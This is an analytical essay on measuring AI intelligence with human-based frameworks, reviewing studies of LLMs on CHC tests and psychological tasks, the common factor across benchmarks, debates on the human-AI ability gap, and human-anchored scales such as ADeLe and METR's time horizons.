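The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is the leading account of the broad and narrow abilities under the general factor. In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) used the theory to test language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on four of the broad abilities: reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. Reddy reports nine models, but the preprint lists one of them twice.

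Reddy scored every answer in two ways and converted the results into IQs, which ranged from 85 to 121. Exact matching counted an answer only if it was identical to the expected one. In the other method, a language model judged whether the answer contained the right idea. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.175 over 1,800 answers. On acquired knowledge, every model scored 100 percent by exact matching, but the judge gave them between 25 and 62 percent. Reddy calls this pattern a statistical impossibility under valid measurement and concludes that human frameworks are fundamentally incompatible with language models.

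The conclusion doesn't follow. Both scores describe the same answers, so if they disagree, at least one scoring method is unreliable. To learn whether the test works differently in people, Reddy would have needed a sample of people who took it and a comparison of the two groups' loadings or difficulties, but the preprint has neither.

The figures for acquired knowledge look like a scoring fault. An answer identical to the expected one must contain the right idea, so a working judge could not fail most such answers. In Reddy's own example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with a full sentence about Paris and gets zero for exact matching, yet every model scores 100 percent on such questions in the results table. In the abstract, accuracy on acquired knowledge is close to zero in one sentence and perfect in the next.

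This fault also accounts for much of the low correlation. The two scores correlate 0.69 on reasoning, 0.36 on mathematics, and 0.33 on reading and writing. No correlation can be calculated for acquired knowledge, because one of the scores never varies. Combining all four areas gives a correlation lower than any of these three.

The IQs are no more dependable. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an IQ of 121 under one formula and 81 under an item response model. Claude 3 Opus equals or beats GPT-4 Turbo on all four abilities under both scoring methods, yet its IQ is lower, at 85 versus 99.

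Reddy does identify one real problem. Answer keys written for people are designed for short replies, and language models tend to add explanations, so strict scoring can mark a correct answer wrong. Better scoring can fix this failure of invariance.

### Language models on psychologists' tasks

In a more careful study, *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models written versions of 13 tasks from experimental psychology and compared the results with published data from people.

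On digit span, a test of memory for strings of digits, people repeated lists of nine digits correctly 33 percent of the time, and the models 75 percent. When asked to repeat three digits backwards, people succeeded 96 percent of the time and the models 61 percent. In Rasch terms, the long forward list is about 3.9 logits harder than the short backward one for people, but about 0.6 logits easier for the models. This conversion is rough because it treats each group's average as if it were one test-taker. The forward task didn't measure the models' memory, because the digits stayed visible throughout and the models could copy them.

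In the Stroop task, the test-taker names the color a word is shown in while ignoring the word, which may name a different color. When the two conflicted, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent in people and from 93 to 56 percent in models. If a study had reported only the direction of the effect, the models would have seemed human-like. The nine largest models came much closer to people on this task, but across the whole battery of tests, larger models were not consistently more like people.

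In another task, test-takers bet a small or large amount on each answer. In people, this is a way to measure whether they know when they are right. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet, including one that was right 87 percent of the time and always bet low. When Hou and colleagues changed the labels on the bets, many models kept choosing the same letter, whatever amount it stood for, so for those models the task mostly measured a preference for a label.

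Hou and colleagues also asked whether the psychologists' categories, such as working memory and cognitive control, described the models. If they did, a model's results on one working-memory task should help predict its results on another, beyond what its general level predicts. The categories did not reliably improve these predictions, and about 15 percent of random groupings of the tasks predicted at least as well. In simulations where the categories mattered about as much as they do in human data, the psychologists' grouping almost always beat at least 95 percent of random ones, so the method could probably have detected a pattern as strong as the one in people. But a direct comparison with 345 people on five of the tasks was too imprecise to establish a difference between people and models.

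The study has two serious limits. Nobody gave the written versions to people, so some of the differences may come from the change of format. The models were also fairly small and openly available, well behind the strongest systems of 2026. The study is good evidence that tasks built for people can measure something else in a machine, but weak evidence about what they measure in the best current systems.

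### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think these mismatches show that intelligent beings can't all be ranked, even roughly, from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so over a broad range of both. There are very many possible goals and environments, and there is no correct way to list or weight them.

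The weight given to each ability can decide who scores higher overall. Suppose a system scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in visual tasks, and a person scores 60 and 90. With equal weights, the person leads by 75 to 67.5. If mathematics counts double, the system leads by about 77 to 70. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single score for general intelligence has this problem, because an equally plausible formula would give a very different result.

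They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and can make errors that few people would make. Prunty and colleagues found such uneven profiles in the six systems they tested. Performance varied more between abilities than between model families.

One practical conclusion from this view is that an odd failure does not disprove great ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image-recognition systems that label ordinary pictures very well but go wrong after changes that people can't see. Critics took these errors as proof that the systems understood nothing, but later experiments suggested that the systems were responding consistently to features invisible to people. Optical illusions fool people too, and we don't conclude from this that people lack general intelligence.

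The other conclusion is that a high IQ score does not prove broad ability. Doing well on the puzzles in an IQ test may be a sign of wider abilities in people, because the two go together in us. Somebody would have to show that they also go together in AI systems.

I think both conclusions are sound, but the case against a single line has limits. If one system were better than another at every task, it would score higher overall under any positive weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will surpass people at virtually everything while its design remains so different from ours, but that is a prediction about AI. They also concede that a single number leaves out less when abilities are more strongly correlated. Many of these correlations are strong among language models.

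### The common factor among models

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which the correlation between benchmarks averaged 0.56 in one and 0.73 in the other. Both figures are higher than the average correlation between human abilities.

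Researchers summarize such correlations by finding the single weighted total of the scores that accounts for the most variation in them. In people, this total accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. For AI systems, he found that it accounted for 90 percent across five benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, coding and knowledge. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) reported 75 percent for a larger collection in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*.

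| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 psychological tasks | 39% |

The statistical methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the range suggests that the factor's size depends heavily on which tests are used. The percentage was highest for a few academic benchmarks and lowest for a varied set of psychological tasks.

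A strong common factor can also arise without any common ability. Among children aged 6 to 16, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age. Most studies of language models mix old and new models, or small and large ones, which is like testing children of all ages together. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and later ones good at everything. He adds that models learn from overlapping collections of text, and that developers try to improve scores on well-known benchmarks.

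Hou and colleagues corrected for each model's size, measured by its number of adjustable values. The share of variation explained by the common factor fell from 39 to 27 percent, so size accounted for only part of that factor.

Krakauer instead compared models from the same period, which is closer to comparing children of the same age. On four benchmarks, the factor's share was 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 percent among those released after September 2024. He suggests that models trained to reason at length have begun to specialize. He may be right, but the later figure rests on four models. With four models and four benchmarks, unrelated scores would give an average share of around 60 percent, so the result is very weak evidence that the factor has declined or that any of it remains. Krakauer himself treats his findings as provisional, partly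 because the samples are small.

Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac thought their factor was better described as general achievement than as intelligence, and that they found little evidence that the models could reason about new problems. This distinction rests on the requirement that an intelligence test present problems that are new to the test-taker. A model trained on an enormous amount of text may do well on many benchmarks because its training included material similar to what each one tests.

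The common factor is useful for comparing models. If a new model resembles earlier ones and excels on several benchmarks, it will probably do well on similar benchmarks. But two populations can each have a strong common factor without having the same one. To find out whether people and models share one, researchers would have to give many of each the same questions in the same format, then compare each question's loading and difficulty across the two groups. The limited results from *CogBattery* give some reason to expect differences.

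Such a study is possible only while people and AI systems overlap in ability. As with neighboring school grades, both groups must get some of the shared questions right and some wrong. Researchers could check invariance among systems of roughly human ability, but they would have to assume it still held for much stronger ones.

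## How large could the gap between humans and AI systems be?

If AI systems are only slightly more able than the best people, test makers could repair most human tests by adding harder questions. This repair would be much more difficult if the gap were very large, because nobody could norm the questions and perhaps nobody could answer them. Researchers disagree about how large the gap could become. A mind can also exceed ours in several ways, and tests measure some of these better than others.

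### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms that a mind far above ours could take. *Superintelligence 5*, written for an online reading group, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at work that they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

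Speed and number of copies both have a true zero, so it makes sense to multiply either one by a factor. Bostrom's estimate that electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons has a clear meaning, and so does a thousand copies of one system. Quality of intelligence has no such scale, and *Superintelligence 5* notes that it isn't obvious how to multiply it by any particular factor. The same difficulty arises in saying that someone with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

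An ordinary timed intelligence test captures little of a large difference in speed. Suppose a test allows 40 minutes for 40 questions, and a person gets the first 30 right before time runs out. The same mind running a third faster would finish the test and might get 40. At 1,000 times its original speed, it would finish in about three seconds with the same score. An examiner with a stopwatch could measure the difference, but the score would not reflect it. The extra speed would matter far more on a project that takes a person a year of uninterrupted thought, which the faster mind would complete in under nine hours.

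Copies of a system could answer questions more accurately by voting. If each copy has a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 copies will be right about 98 percent of the time. Real copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so they would gain less from voting. The main advantage of a large group is that it can divide up long projects, but there is almost nothing to divide in a question that takes one minute.

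A test can measure differences in the quality of thinking only up to the hardest question its writers can answer. A system that could answer far harder questions would get the same perfect score as a very able person.

Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, since a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. We can therefore learn little from a test result about what a system could become.

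### How wide is the human range?

The best-known argument for a very large gap is that people differ little from one another compared with the full range of possible intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein because we deal socially only with other humans. He preferred a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end and much empty space above them.

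Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* discusses the argument that people should occupy a narrow band among possible minds, because all human brains have nearly the same design, whereas getting from a mouse to a human took an enormous amount of evolution. An AI system that reached the bottom of this band would then need little further improvement to pass the top. Alexander says that, on this view, AI could take ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee and later go from an average person to Einstein in a day.

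The research group AI Impacts disagrees. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that the human range is wide compared with what lies below it:

- In one study, the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous.
- In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100.
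- The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although human bodies are also very much alike.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. The range of Putnam scores depends on how hard the questions were. If the same students took a school arithmetic test, nearly all would get full marks. Tenfold differences in output are real, but may reflect learning, effort or luck as well as ability, as AI Impacts partly acknowledges.

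AI Impacts' other evidence is how long machines took to get from weak to strong human performance. Its first estimates were about 40 years for chess and 25 for Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and Katja Grace's companion page on Go (2020) give longer estimates. Other pages in the series cover the video game StarCraft (2020); diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs (2018); and ImageNet, a large collection of pictures to classify (2020).

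| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the best human (2006) | 49 |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur (1952) | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | about 40 |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Above the best human (2017) | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | about 21 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | about 10 |
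| ImageNet | Untrained human (2012) | Trained human (2015) | 3 |

Some of the dates are rough. The starting date for chess, for example, comes from a published graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. Even so, machines took decades to cross the human range in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they will pass through it almost unnoticed.

It is less clear whether they also show that the range is wide. A chess champion has practiced for years longer than a beginner, so the distance between them reflects training as well as talent. Yudkowsky's claim is about intelligence, and the range would be narrower among people who had trained equally hard. AI Impacts concedes that general intelligence may behave differently from these skills, partly because training affects it less.

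The time AI takes to cross a range of ability is also a poor measure of how wide that range is. In diabetic retinopathy, programs needed about ten years to cover the short distance from just below expert level to expert level. In Go, as Alexander notes, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, yet six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly argues that even if the range of human ability is narrow, AI developers won't necessarily cross it in days or weeks.

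### Why similar brains can perform differently

Yudkowsky treats the similarity of human brains as evidence that the best and worst of them are close in ability. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace replied that the smartest people may have a better copy of the same design rather than a better design.

She compared people to a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. Someone who builds a first car from scratch and reaches the same low speed can't expect such quick improvement, because that car lacks the design work already present in the broken rocket car.

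Harmful mutations could be the human equivalent of the broken fuel tank. Each generation acquires new ones, and natural selection removes some of the old. Eventually the two processes balance, leaving people with different amounts of damage. If many of these mutations affect the brain, people will differ noticeably in intelligence, however hard it is to improve on the human design. Grace concluded that we can learn little from the spread in human intelligence about how hard it would be to build a better mind.

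Alexander thought this left the original puzzle unsolved, since the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He suggested that tasks such as chess may exaggerate human differences because brains did not evolve to do them. He compared a person playing chess to a child who has a powerful computer that runs only one building game, and who must make a calculator out of the game's blocks. On this view, a weak player may play almost as badly as possible despite having a brain far more powerful than any mouse's.

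He also considered whether the human range is as wide as the distance from people to other animals. Encephalization quotient, a measure that relates brain size to body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract (5 against 2), but smaller if we divide (a factor of 3 against 5). This choice affects the whole dispute because nobody has a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of intelligence for mice, people and machines, so "narrow" and "wide" have no agreed meaning. AI Impacts says that it has no such general measure either, and instead uses how hard it would be to build a machine of a given level.

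### How much room is there above people?

None of this evidence about the human range shows how far ability extends above it, and AI Impacts says it does not address the question. People could span most of the scale from zero to Einstein and still be near the bottom of what is possible.

Games offer some direct evidence. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of skill, predicts how they will split the points. As of 2020, the highest human rating on record was 2882, and the best program that year was rated 3558. That difference predicts that the human would score about 2 percent against the program, though this figure is rough because the ratings come from different pools of players and may not be comparable. Programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year in the 14 years after 2006, so the rate of improvement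 seems not to have changed much at human level. AI Impacts knew of no upper limit.

Go programs surpassed people much faster. According to Grace, the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind announced in October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May, an improvement of about 360 Elo points in five months. Skill at checkers can't exceed perfect play, which researchers worked out when they solved the game in 2007. How far AI systems can surpass people therefore varies by task, and games with fixed rules are a poor guide to science or politics.

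In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2017) uses research on human experts to approach those harder cases. He divides expertise into recognizing patterns and mentally simulating what will happen next. The psychologist Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, found that people's simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, and suspected that working memory sets the limit. A computer model can already contain thousands of variables, so an AI system that could combine its knowledge in one simulation might predict much further ahead.

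Sotala's best example is a forecasting contest in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events. Researchers measured their accuracy with the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent gives 0.5. After one year, the best forecasters averaged 0.25 and the others 0.37. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would get these scores by giving the correct answer a probability of about 65 and 57 percent, respectively. The best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, even though few of them were specialists and some spent only a few hours a day forecasting. Sotala infers that modest improvements in thinking can bring large gains in foresight.

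He also asks whether higher ability stops bringing further benefits near the top of the human range. A long-running American study followed thousands of exceptionally talented young people into adulthood. About 1 percent of the general population held a patent. Among people in the top 1 percent of ability, the share was 3.8 percent in the lowest quarter and 7.5 percent in the highest. In a group selected as one in 10,000, it was 19 percent. Patents also depend on interests and opportunities, but the share of people holding one kept rising with ability.

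Sotala lists limits on human brains such as the width of the birth canal, the brain's need for energy and the speed of signals in neurons. These have little to do with the value of intelligence, so it would be a strange coincidence if more intelligence became useless at exactly the level they allow. This is a good argument that AI systems could be usefully more intelligent than people, but it can't show by how much, because all of its evidence comes from within the human range.

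*How Smart Are Humans?*, an online forum post, argues for a smaller gap. Much of our lead over other animals may come from language, which lets each generation build on the last. If language was a single step that can't be repeated, people may be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, and AI might produce "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". The post also suggests that human brains may already do some mental tasks nearly as efficiently as possible, but grants that AI systems would still benefit from running faster and being easy to copy.

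A commenter replied that copying is a far better way to pass on knowledge than language, so a group of such systems could be as hard to control as one vastly superior mind. If the post is right, the gap would lie mainly in speed and numbers, which tests of individuals mostly don't measure.

### Noise, chaos and waiting

More intelligence may also achieve less than expected, because some of what people can't do is impossible or slow at any level of intelligence. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argues that predictions become more uncertain the further ahead they reach, until extra computing power no longer improves them.

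Chaotic systems such as the weather show why. A small error in the starting measurements keeps doubling, so

forecast range = doubling time × log₂(largest useful error / starting error)

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once its error has grown a thousandfold, it stays useful for about 20 days. Measuring everything 1,000 times more precisely would add only another 20 days. A brilliant forecaster with the same instruments could build a better model of the weather but would still face this limit.

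Experiments impose a different limit because they take time. Suppose a project needs five years of thinking followed by five years of waiting for results. Thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the thinking to about two days, but the project still takes about five years. A faster mind might need fewer experiments or run several at once, but thinking faster doesn't shorten the time a patient takes to recover.

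Adding more minds may also bring diminishing returns. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, but did not present the analysis there. Others in the discussion thought earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries first. A million copies of a good researcher might therefore make much less than a million times as much progress.

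Sotala accepts that these limits are real but doubts that people are close to them. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, so a subject that looks unpredictable to us may be predictable to a better-equipped mind. Even where luck matters, as in poker, a better player wins more often. A system also doesn't need to foresee everything if it can react to events faster than its opponents.

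On experiments, he points out that AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. Mathematics and software security may also need little contact with the outside world, whereas physics would probably require new experiments. His reply is most convincing for subjects where a system can easily check its own work. The gap between what people and machines can achieve could therefore be very large in mathematics and much smaller in long-range political forecasting, even if the underlying difference in ability were the same.

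### What a perfect score in mathematics would mean

Even in mathematics, a test score may reveal little about the size of the gap. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems from the research organization Epoch AI. When Epoch launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system scored about 5 percent. A hypothetical system that solved 42 of 43 equally difficult problems 14 months later would score nearly 98 percent.

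In a rough Rasch calculation, a score of 5 percent would put the first system about 2.9 logits below the difficulty of the problems, and 42 out of 43 would put the second 3.7 logits above it. That would be a gain of about 6.6 logits in 14 months, but the standard error of the later estimate would be a full logit. One more correct answer would make the score perfect, and a perfect score sets no upper limit on the estimate.

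The speed of such a climb couldn't supply the information missing from the score. It would show how quickly systems had moved through the range of difficulty that the problem writers chose, and the writers could choose only problems whose answers they could establish. Some later part of the scale might be much harder or much easier to climb.

The speed at which programs cross the human range also doesn't indicate how far past it they can go. On ImageNet, programs went from untrained to trained human accuracy in three years, but their error rate was by then 4.5 percent, so they had very little left to gain on that test. Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range and then gained more than 600 rating points. Chess could keep measuring their progress because each new program gave the others a harder opponent, whereas the difficulty of the Tier 4 problems is fixed.

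## Can scales anchored in human performance be extended upwards?

A norm-referenced score stops at the best person because it is a rank, but a human-anchored scale can go further. Such a scale takes its unit from people, such as the share who succeed at a task or the time a skilled person needs, and uses it to measure other things. For example, James Watt based horsepower on a horse, but the unit works equally well for engines far more powerful than any horse.

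Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite horsepower to argue for measuring AI in units based on human performance. They also imagine using the average human foot as a unit to measure people's feet and then other objects. These analogies are the best case for extending human scales upward, because a unit's origin doesn't limit how large a quantity it can measure.

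We can measure a bridge in feet because we can lay feet end to end to make lengths greater than any real foot. To extend a scale of ability beyond human performance, we need a similar way to get from amounts of ability that people have to amounts that nobody has.

### Matching a well-educated adult

The most direct human anchor is a list of things people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, adapts tasks from human test batteries, and assigns 10 points to each ability, so that a total of 100 means AGI.

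GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got all 10 points in mathematics and all 10 in reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. The battery is good at exposing this kind of weakness, which wouldn't show up in a list of exam results.

The score can't show how strong a system's best abilities are. A later system that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would get the same 10 points in mathematics as GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted to measure abilities that well-educated people often have rather than the combined talents of all such people. They note that current systems are already far smarter than people at some specific tasks.

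Removing the cap would be easy for a few of the abilities. Reaction time is measured in milliseconds, reading speed in words per minute and memory span in digits, and all of these units extend beyond the human range. Nobody has a comparable unit for reasoning about new problems. Units for different abilities also don't convert into one another, so a thousandfold improvement in memory span and a tenfold improvement in reading speed can't be added together to give an amount of intelligence.

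### Percentiles of educated adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets out a framework that compares an AI system with a range of people instead of one typical adult. It lists ten faculties. Eight are more basic, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. People and AI systems would do the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

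The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This choice affects every result. For example, if these adults average half a standard deviation above all adults on some faculty, a system that scored at their median would be at the 69th percentile of all adults.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range. Hardly any person could do the same. If scores follow a bell curve and the faculties correlate at 0.5, roughly the average correlation between human abilities, only about one person in 100,000 reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. A sample of 1,000 people would probably include no one who does, although about ten would reach that level on each faculty.

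Burnell and colleagues warn against concluding much from a 99th-percentile profile, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. They consider a somewhat stronger test, requiring the system to match or beat the best person in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around that top score is hard to quantify. The top score also depends on the sample's size. On a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people should score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 about 4.4. A system scoring 4.0 standard deviations above the mean would probably beat everyone in the smaller sample but lose to someone in the larger one.

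Percentiles stop at that maximum, but the framework also allows an item response model, which could place systems above everyone in the sample as long as the questions were hard enough.

Burnell and colleagues want to test a whole system, including any built-in tools, and to give the human participants the same tools. This is fair for a calculator or a search engine. But some systems can call on other AI systems, and a person who can do the same no longer provides a purely human baseline. As AI tools improve, the scores of people using them would increasingly reflect the tools.

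### Rarity as a unit of difficulty

Another approach is to grade the tasks. ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, has 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale has a rubric that describes what a task requires at each level, from 0 up to 5 and above. A language model applies the rubrics to each question, so a single question can get a high level for reasoning and a low one for attention. An analyst can therefore grade a test's difficulty without anyone having taken it.

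The rubrics alone don't make level 3 in reasoning comparable with level 3 in attention. Romero and colleagues try to achieve this by tying the levels to the world's population with the formula

L = −log_B(p)

where L is the level, p is the share of all people who would succeed, and B is the factor by which that share shrinks at each step. ADeLe originally assumed that B was about 10 on every scale.

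| Level, if B = 10 | Share of people who succeed | Number of people alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | everybody | 8.2 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 820 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 82 million |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 9.9 | 1 in 8.2 billion | 1 |

The human reference ends near level 9.9. If nobody can do a task, p is zero and the formula gives an infinite level, so two tasks beyond all people get the same level even if one is much harder. We could extend the scale by imagining a larger population, so that a level 12 task would be one that a single person could do among a trillion people like us. This has a clear meaning, but as with an IQ of 210, it is supported only by an assumption about the shape of the curve.

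Human data run out well below level 9.9. Romero and colleagues used five public collections of test results, including PISA (an international test of 15-year-olds) and a short reasoning test that about 168,000 British adults took. A sample of that size can't show how rare success is on questions much above level 5.2, and most of the questions were far easier than that.

None of these samples represents the world, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to adjust the results. In one PISA question, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19 percent succeeded. The models had to estimate what percentage of all living people would succeed, taking into account factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. Romero and colleagues then compared the rubric levels with these estimates and calculated the base that best fitted each scale. The last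 column below uses these bases in the formula.

| Scale | Calibrated base B | Fit (R², where 1 is a perfect line) | Level only one living person reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 0.65 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.86 | 8.0 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 0.64 | 12 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 0.77 | 14 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 0.57 | 41 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 0.43 | 49 |

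(Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to read and complete the task.)

The bases differ so much that a given level can't have meant the same thing on different scales. One step up in volume reduces the number of people who can succeed to about a thirtieth, while one step up in comprehension leaves more than half. Romero and colleagues give the comprehension base as about 1 in their text but 1.60 in their table. A base of exactly 1 would mean people found the higher levels no harder than the lower ones.

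The result of level 49 for the best reader alive is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating the comprehension scale. Its rubric has only a handful of levels, and its base comes from a line fitted to at most five averages. Romero and colleagues conclude that the rubric's upper levels are too easy and need harder questions. Because these levels need rewriting even within the human range, the scale is a poor basis for predictions above that range.

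### Does rarity give a ratio scale?

Romero and colleagues claim that their levels form a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. The formula does have a meaningful zero, the level at which everybody succeeds, and changing the base only multiplies all the levels by a constant, so level 4 is twice level 2 in any base. If one person in 100 can do a level 2 task, one in 10,000 can do a level 4 task, which makes success at level 4 as rare as two randomly chosen people both succeeding at level 2.

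This makes it a ratio scale of rarity, and rarity depends on the population. Suppose a tenth of the world's people have studied algebra and nobody else can solve algebra problems. If one person in 100 can solve one algebra problem and one in 1,000 can solve another, the problems are at levels 2 and 3. Among people who have studied algebra, the success rates are one in 10 and one in 100, so the same problems are at levels 1 and 2. The harder problem is 1.5 times as difficult as the easier one when measured against everyone, but twice as difficult when measured against people who have studied algebra. The ratio changes because changing the population moves the scale's zero, as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does.

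The world population is also a problematic reference group. It includes babies and people with cognitive decline, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, so probably no test question is at level 0.

Romero and colleagues' calibration also undermines the claim about ratios. They fit a line with an intercept for each scale, and the intercepts range from −0.55 for volume to 2.55 for atypicality, a measure of how unusual a task is. A zero therefore doesn't correspond to the same degree of rarity on every rubric. They call their last step an "affine" alignment, which can shift a scale as well as stretch it, and a ratio scale doesn't allow a shift.

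The estimates of p are the other weak point. To test the language models, Romero and colleagues told them how often a subgroup, such as younger people, had answered a question correctly, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests, five models' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.92 to 0.98. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the correlations were 0.53 to 0.71.

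For comparison, the subgroup's own rates without any adjustment gave an average correlation of 0.95 on ICAR and 0.83 on TIMSS. The comparison is rough because these unadjusted figures are averages over groups, but the language models seem to have made the ranking of questions worse on TIMSS. They did reduce the errors on ICAR, from about 7 percentage points to between 3 and 4.

On TIMSS, the correlation varied greatly between groups of countries. It was about 0.59 in a cluster dominated by English-speaking and other Western countries, and about 0.02 in another that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. They may be right, but most of the world's people live outside the countries where it worked.

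Extrapolating from a test's participants to all of humanity is harder still, and nobody has the true success rates to check the results against. Different models' estimates of these rates vary widely. On 57 questions from TIMSS, one model's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. If all five models were given the same questions, the first model's estimates must have differed from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average. With a base of 1.6, a 34-point gap between success rates of 50 and 16 percent is the difference between levels 1.5 and 3.9.

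The validation therefore supports the modest claim that language models can adjust success rates on simple reasoning questions between similar groups of people. It doesn't test whether equal steps in level correspond to equal steps in anything else, and it includes no tasks beyond human ability.

### Hours of human work

Time is a better unit because it has a true zero and hours can be added together. The best-known attempt to measure AI in human time is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes 50 percent of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

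METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

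P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(horizon / human time)))

where P is the chance of success and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the Rasch formula, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours and b is 0.6. Its chance of success is 50 percent on a two-hour task, 65 percent on a one-hour task and 35 percent on a four-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon, which METR also reports, is about 24 minutes.

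The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI system works. METR says that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The time a task takes people works as a measure of difficulty because it predicts AI success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original research, suggests that AI systems fail more because they struggle to string many actions together than because they lack the skills for single steps. That explanation applies to the systems of 2025. If a later system could string together any number of steps, it would fail for other reasons, and task length might no longer predict its failures.

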